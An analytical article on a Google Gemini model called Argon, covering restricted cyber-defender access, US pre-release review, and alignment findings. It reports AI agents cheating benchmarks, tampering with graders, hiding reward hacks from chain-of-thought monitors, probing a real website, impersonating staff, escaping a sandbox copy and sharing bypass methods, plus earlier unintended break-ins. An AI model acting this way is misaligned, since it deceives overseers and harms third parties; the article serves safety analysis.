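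Kovacs called this "guardrail-free access" in a headline, but Zorz specifies that the version lacks *cyber* guardrails. Google presumably kept the safeguards against CBRN misuse, since a hospital's security team doesn't need help with nerve agents. Google's internal teams also get the version without cyber guardrails.

Only some partners had Argon on 30 September. On 13 October, Google announced it was expanding the program to hundreds more. If that means at least 200, the program grew by about a third or more in six weeks.

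### What the defenders found

The known results come mostly from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. Through a program called Scan for Good, Wiz searches critical public infrastructure for dangerous weaknesses and repairs them free of charge. Google reported three finds made with Argon:

- **Hospital software.** Argon found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google said that earlier frontier models had missed it.
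- **Government data.** Argon helped to identify a gap that could have exposed sensitive government data.
- **A master key.** Anyone could get around the restrictions on a public file download and obtain a key that gave administrator access. Wiz fixed this flaw with Argon's help.

The hospital case is the most striking and the hardest to check. Zorz wrote on 1 October that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Bruce (2026) also noted the missing name a day later in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*. If the flaw was still open, Google had a good reason to withhold the name, because it would have told attackers where to look. But outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was, or whether hospitals are now safer, until they know the product and can see a fix.

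Earlier models missed the flaw, which suggests that Argon is better at this work, but one case is weak evidence. A model that finds a flaw in 30% of its attempts will miss it three times in a row about a third of the time, so an older model might have found this one on a fourth try.

Google's broader internal tests measured Argon's ability to find flaws in complex programs written in 20 programming languages. Wiz also had it probe live web systems without seeing their source code, as an outside attacker would. Argon did better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the parts of a system open to attack, finding flaws and producing evidence that they were real. The comparison shows that Fairwind partners gained by moving to Argon, but not that Argon was better than GPT-6 Astra, which tied with it at repairing flaws on a public benchmark.

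Google chose these cases, and they don't show how many flaws the partners found or fixed during the preview, or how many of Argon's reports were false alarms. Those totals would be much better evidence of the value of early access.

### The case for a head start

An attacker and a defender who use equally good models will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first leaves fewer for the attacker to find. Flynn calls this head start an "adaptation window", in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get the new abilities. Defenders also have an advantage because they can usually read their own source code, and because a company that repairs a flaw in a common component can protect millions of users with one update.

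Google also used the staged release to adjust its safeguards, based on feedback from the first testers. Even if no partner had patched anything in those 13 days, Google could have released a better-protected model afterward. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, described the decision to withhold Argon from the public as a safety measure.

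### The case against it

The 13-day preview was short by the standards of the field. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given developers 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details.

Some projects were also struggling more to handle reports of flaws than to find them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that a vast number of devices use. In May, four months before Argon, Willison (2026) quoted him on the pressure AI-assisted reports were putting on his team. Security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average, and their quality was far higher than before. At that rate, a team would receive at least 13 more reports during a preview as long as Argon's. A better tool for finding flaws would lengthen the queue unless it also reduced the time needed to handle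 each report.

Google's answer is automatic repair, and Flynn wrote that CodeMender can produce a verified patch in minutes instead of weeks. But somebody still has to decide whether to accept the patch, and Google's own engineers rejected four of the six changes that Argon proposed for the Agent Development Kit. Those changes were meant to make the software faster, so the figure may not apply to security fixes, but it shows why review takes time.

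A patch protects only those who install it. It can temporarily raise the risk for everyone else, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw it fixes. Small organisations are often slow to install patches. Google's charity pays for 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Organisations that rely on such help are unlikely to install a patch within days unless their supplier does it for them.

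Vetting can also fail, because Google checks organisations but their employees use the model. Suppose 650 partners each give 20 people access, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 73%. Phishing-resistant logins and usage records reduce that risk, but every new partner adds to it. A smaller program would be safer, but it would leave more hospitals and power companies without the model.

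People other than defenders also had access to a strong model in early October, because Astra had been on sale since 3 September. An attacker who could get around Astra's safeguards could use it without waiting for Argon.

The strongest reply to the complaint about the 13 days is that defenders' head start continued after 13 October. The public got a version with safeguards, while defenders could still use one without cyber restrictions. Defenders keep an advantage as long as the safeguards hold. That advantage shrinks when someone finds a reliable jailbreak or releases a similarly capable model with freely downloadable weights, because users can remove that model's safeguards. In September, the best open-weight models were about 11 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap could give defenders months, which is long enough to finish many repairs that take more than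 a two-week preview.

### The US government's review before release

When Google announced Argon, it said it was taking part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before release, Zorz reported. The process stems from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gives the government 30 days to examine a model but no power to approve or block its launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

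The White House finished the testing framework by early August, weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They would therefore provide little information about Argon's biological safeguards.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American systems, has a key role. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The agency has reasons both to fix flaws and to leave them unpatched, since an unpatched flaw can be useful for spying.

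Sources disagree about how voluntary the process is in practice. Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also said that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. An official replied that the White House doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, because a company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse a request. It is not publicly known whether officials had any say in choosing the partners who got Argon first.

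The rules of the tests weren't public either. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details were confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the framework. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models for the tests. But outsiders need at least the criteria to tell what result would have worried the testers.

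In its statement, Google said it was taking part, but not whether the government had finished testing Argon or what it found. Officials would have needed the model by 13 September to have it for a full 30 days before the general release, and by 31 August to have it for 30 days before the first outside defenders got it.

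## Alignment tests and misbehaviour in training

Alignment tests examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. In Google's tests, Argon took shortcuts or cheated in 2% of its attempts at coding benchmarks. On rare occasions during training, it also tried to tamper with the grading of its work. Tests that gave it a chance to commit sabotage found none. These results are fairly reassuring, but an outside experiment in November was less so. About 40 Argon agents, given an impossible task and ordered never to give up, targeted the website of a real research institute.

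### Shortcuts on coding benchmarks

Google DeepMind assessed Argon for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow website load in under a second. The agent games the specification if it stores a ready-made copy of only the page that the user's test opens, which meets the target as written but leaves every other page slow. It cheats if it changes the timer. It overreaches if it speeds up the site by deleting customer records that nobody told it to touch.

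Argon overreached in this sense when it changed a public data format, against instructions, in its first run on the Agent Development Kit.

At a rate of 2%, a programmer who gave Argon 35 tasks would have slightly more than a 50% chance of getting at least one shortcut, if every task carried the same independent risk. In practice, the rate is probably higher on hard tasks with poorly protected tests, because an agent gains nothing by cheating on a task it can do honestly and can't alter tests it can't reach.

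Cheating may also have raised Argon's benchmark scores a little. If every shortcut earned a pass that Argon would otherwise have missed, its average score would be two points too high. That is more than its 1.6-point lead on Vibe Code Bench but less than its 3.7-point lead on DeepSWE. Cheating may have raised rivals' scores too.

Some of those rivals cheat often when given an easy opportunity. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early results from a benchmark that includes honeypots, tasks with an obvious but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, in about 30%. These rates are not directly comparable with Argon's 2%, which Google measured on coding benchmarks, whose designers try to keep shortcuts out. A model that cheats on 2% of those tasks could still cheat on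 a third of the honeypots.

Cheating is also easy to undercount. peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for errors by the automatic graders, because the model's description of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in that description differed from the ones in its code.

The closest comparison for Gemini came by accident, from a study of teamwork by six DeepMind researchers. They had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. The researchers told each agent not to cheat and warned that the system would reject any attempt to do so and give it zero credit, but only the grader enforced this warning.

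In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems without cheating. Then one of them noticed that the grader would accept a file that redefined the symbols in a theorem, so that the same text stated something trivially true. The system copied every accepted solution into a shared library, where the other agents could study it, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted files for the remaining 34 problems. 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the swarm responded by auditing the others' work, boycotting the task or filing complaints.

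A rate per attempt, like Argon's 2%, can mislead a company that runs agents in teams, because once one agent finds the flaw, the others can copy what it did.

### Tampering with the grader

Google described Argon's attempts to tamper with grading as rare. Such attempts are more serious than ordinary shortcuts because training makes tampering more likely if it works. If a successful trick became 10% more common with each round of training, one that started in 1 of every 10,000 attempts would appear in 1 of every 100 after about 48 rounds. Finding the attempts while they are rare gives a developer time to repair the grader.

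Google interprets this behaviour as an agent trying too hard to finish its task. On this view, Argon has learned that finished work earns a reward but has not learned well enough which methods are off limits, and it has no hidden aim. The remedies would be better-protected graders, clearer limits and some credit for honestly reporting that a task can't be done.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst who called the cyberattack result "a score on Google's own exam", warned about models that game their graders. This should concern customers, because they grade a model's work once they start using it. A company may pay for an agent by the number of support requests it closes, or accept its code when the automatic tests pass. An agent that closes requests without solving them does the same damage whether it is overeager or intends to deceive.

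Google describes a motive and Gogia describes a consequence, so both can be right. The motive still matters for predicting what the model will do next. An overeager agent should stop when it learns that the user doesn't want the shortcut, and it has no reason to hide what it did, whereas an agent that pursues only a high score would continue wherever nobody can check. The Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that cheated in the DeepMind study did so against an explicit instruction, which counts against overeagerness as the explanation, though those agents used an older model.

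### When training penalises the written reasoning

Google's most useful alignment finding comes from a small training run in which a grader could see the chain of thought and penalised what it found there. Google's researchers went back to this run to estimate how such pressure affects reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google DeepMind's safety report.

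Over the course of training, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less common, while the features of its solutions that usually go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An example makes it easier to see how these numbers fit together. Say that the model committed 100 hacks in a batch at the start, and that the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking:

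| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacking rose by about a quarter over the run, and silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone judging the run by what the model wrote would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The amount the model wrote about hacking also fell much faster than the number of hacks it admitted, so it seems to have written less about the hacks it still mentioned.

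Training penalised the model for admitting a hack, so it could avoid the penalty by hacking without saying so. Suppose passing the tests earns one point and admitting a hack loses half a point. A model that can solve a problem honestly 40% of the time averages 0.4 points if it tries to do so. It gets 0.5 points if it hacks and admits it, and a full point if it hacks and says nothing. Training reinforces the behaviour that scores best, which here is hacking without admitting it. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Leaving out the admission is also a much smaller change than learning to solve a problem that was too hard.

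In a second, comparable run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. The decline in the first run was therefore probably not a side effect of long training, such as a general drift towards shorter or vaguer reasoning. Google's researchers concluded that the pressure on the thoughts had caused it.

The two runs show that a penalty on reasoning can hide hacking, but they are weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking. Models often find more ways to exploit a grader as training goes on, with or without a penalty, and the result quoted from the second run concerns only what the model wrote. Both are also small, single runs, so the exact percentages could differ in a full-sized model.

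The practical rule is to hide the chain of thought from the grader, as Google did in the second run. The grader can still judge the finished work and the actions that led to it. Training then neither rewards nor punishes the reasoning, so people can keep checking it for misbehaviour. This rule also allows developers to monitor a released model's reasoning, as long as the alarms don't feed back into training. Choosing the model version that set off the fewest alarms would bring back a mild form of the same pressure.

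This run was separate from Argon's own training, though some press accounts don't clearly distinguish the two. Google DeepMind said it was "not part of any production model", so the rise to 36.4% is not a measurement of Argon. The run also provides no evidence of how much of Argon's reasoning its graders saw.

A count of cheating based only on a model's reasoning can be too low, because the reasoning doesn't always reveal the cheating. If Google had found Argon's cheating only by reading its reasoning, and had missed 36% of cases, the true rate on coding benchmarks would be about 3% rather than 2%. Inspecting the code as well, as the researchers did in the small run, catches many of the cases that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

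Cheng pointed to another possible problem with monitoring Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any current model in Cheng's October comparison. Nobody knew this when Google released the model in February, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Gemini models in general have more of this control than OpenAI's. A model with this ability can leave a subject out of its chain of thought while still working on it, which makes the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring.

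### Forty agents and an impossible task

The safety company Trajectory Labs tested how Argon agents behaved when the API's safeguards were on and their instructions told them never to stop or give up. It asked the agents for the official answers to questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics from the research institute Epoch AI. The questions did not exist, so the only correct response was to say so.

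About 40 agents instead began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and records of benchmark tests, 凤凰网 reported. Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity and set up an "agent hotline" where the agents could message its staff. Over the next three hours the agents made 36,411 requests, more than three a second, and sent 487 messages, in some of which they posed as real Epoch AI employees or as engineers who needed the benchmark material.

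Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the attacks the next morning, and the two agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised that they were using a copy, looked for the original and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked their route, the agents found another. They also improvised a message board and used it to share ways around the restrictions. One agent posted a method for getting into a deliberately weakened version of the site, and another used it to obtain credentials and open a page.

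This is the most troubling public evidence about Argon's alignment, though the test's set-up partly explains the result. The task was impossible and the instructions ruled out the honest answer, a combination few customers would give an agent. But a user can easily assign an impossible task by accident, for example by asking for a file that a colleague has deleted, and persistent agents are a normal product. Google's own engineers relied on that persistence for their overnight run on the Agent Development Kit.

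The behaviour fits Google's description of an agent trying too hard, since everything the agents did served the task. But that explanation is not very reassuring, because the agents lied about who they were and returned to a real organisation's site after the researchers had moved them away from it. A person who did the same for an employer could face criminal charges, even if they were only trying to do their job well.

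However, the 40 agents exchanged methods, so they can't be treated as independent cases. As in the DeepMind study, much of what the others did may have come from a few inventive agents. The experiment also had no control group given the same task with ordinary instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour came from the order never to give up.

### The intrusions reported in September

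On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during safety tests. The model was almost certainly not Argon. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the break-ins happened in May, and Google wrote in late July that it had started pre-training Gemini 4. A model has to get through most of pre-training before a hacking test makes sense.

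Neither Sabin nor Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, names the version of Gemini. Sabin places the case among breaches in routine testing before release, which suggests the model was not yet on sale. It could have been Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that Google presented in May and later dropped, or another model in development at the time.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several laboratories, ran the exercise. It told the model to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company inside a closed environment. The company shared its name with a real one, and the environment had an unintended internet connection. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found login details in a public code repository and used them to enter protected systems. Sabin reported that the model stopped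 once it recognised that the companies were real, and Kerns wrote that it reportedly retrieved no information.

In the November case, the earlier Gemini model stopped when it recognised a real target, while some Argon agents recognised a copy and went back to the real site. This doesn't show that Argon is worse behaved than its predecessor, because the earlier model had no order to continue at all costs. It may also have had less reason to go on, as its task concerned a fictional company and the real one didn't hold what it was looking for.

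The case matters to Argon mainly because of how Google handled it. Irregular notified the laboratories in late July. Google felt that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with the testing company to change its procedures. That was responsible towards the victims. But most of what the public knows about Argon's behaviour in training comes from Google, and the company did not disclose a relevant incident for about seven weeks.

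### Loss of control

Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't reliably stop it. Argon passed 14 of Google's 15 tests of stealth and situational awareness, so it probably reached the lower threshold in this area, the Tracked Capability Level.

Reaching it does not block a release, but Google has to review the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's report assesses that risk at length and includes a section on the assessment's key assumptions. Google then put the model on sale, in effect judging the remaining risk acceptable even if Argon has many of the skills a model would need to evade oversight.

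When a model is capable of sabotage, the case for its safety has to rest on its inclinations and the controls around it. Sabotage tests examine the inclinations. In a typical test, an agent might be asked to maintain the program that monitors it, and the testers would check whether it weakens that program. Google found no sabotage by Argon, but the strength of that result depends on the number of tests. After 300 clean attempts the true rate could still be as high as 1%, while after 3,000 it is unlikely to be above 0.1%.

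A larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one honeypot, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced cheating from 57% to 53%. Awareness of testing can therefore start to affect behaviour from one version of a model to the next. A similar comparison for Argon would be easy to run and would make the absence of sabotage much more informative, given how well the model did on situational awareness.

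The controls are meant to work even if the test results don't reflect the model's real inclinations. Google DeepMind describes them under the heading "AI Control", which covers monitoring and prevention. For example, a monitor might stop an agent from reading passwords it doesn't need, whatever its reasons. Monitors that rely on the chain of thought can miss misbehaviour that the model's reasoning doesn't reveal, the kind that increased in the small training run, so the controls depend more on monitors that check actions.

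Argon's known misbehaviour was easy to notice. Its agents sent tens of thousands of requests in three hours, and Epoch AI spotted them before anyone told it about the experiment. Obvious misbehaviour is easier to deal with than quiet misbehaviour, but known cases will always underrepresent the quiet kind because it is harder to detect.

### The effect on AI research

Google DeepMind's upper thresholds in this area cover the acceleration of AI research and its full automation. The company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from Argon, which puts the model below both thresholds. "End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a better model, so a tool that only writes code faster may not count.

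Google DeepMind based this on what it calls a holistic assessment, which looked at the research process as a whole. Its other main finding was that some components of the work are being automated but humans remain involved. The remaining human work limits the overall gain. If programming takes 30% of the time in a research project and Argon makes it three times as fast, the project takes 20% less time. Even if programming took no time, the saving would be only 30%, because researchers would still have to choose the experiments, wait for chips to run them and decide what the results mean.

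Google's internal results fit this account. Argon's largest gains in speed were on narrow tasks, and people still had to decide which of its changes to the Agent Development Kit were worth keeping.

The finding is harder to check than a test score because it depends on an estimate of how fast Google would have progressed without the model, which nobody can observe. Google's staff had also used Argon for only a short time before the safety report came out in October, and the benefits of a better research tool may take months to appear in a new model. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about the effect over a year.

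Google's own assessment that people still do part of the work is a useful correction to some of the publicity. Two Chinese headlines at the time of the release were about whether Google had already achieved recursive self-improvement, and in November Kavukcuoglu credited that approach with Gemini's recovery. He may be right that it helped, since AI can make many parts of the work easier without making the whole process much faster. But a self-improving system in the strong sense would do its research without people.
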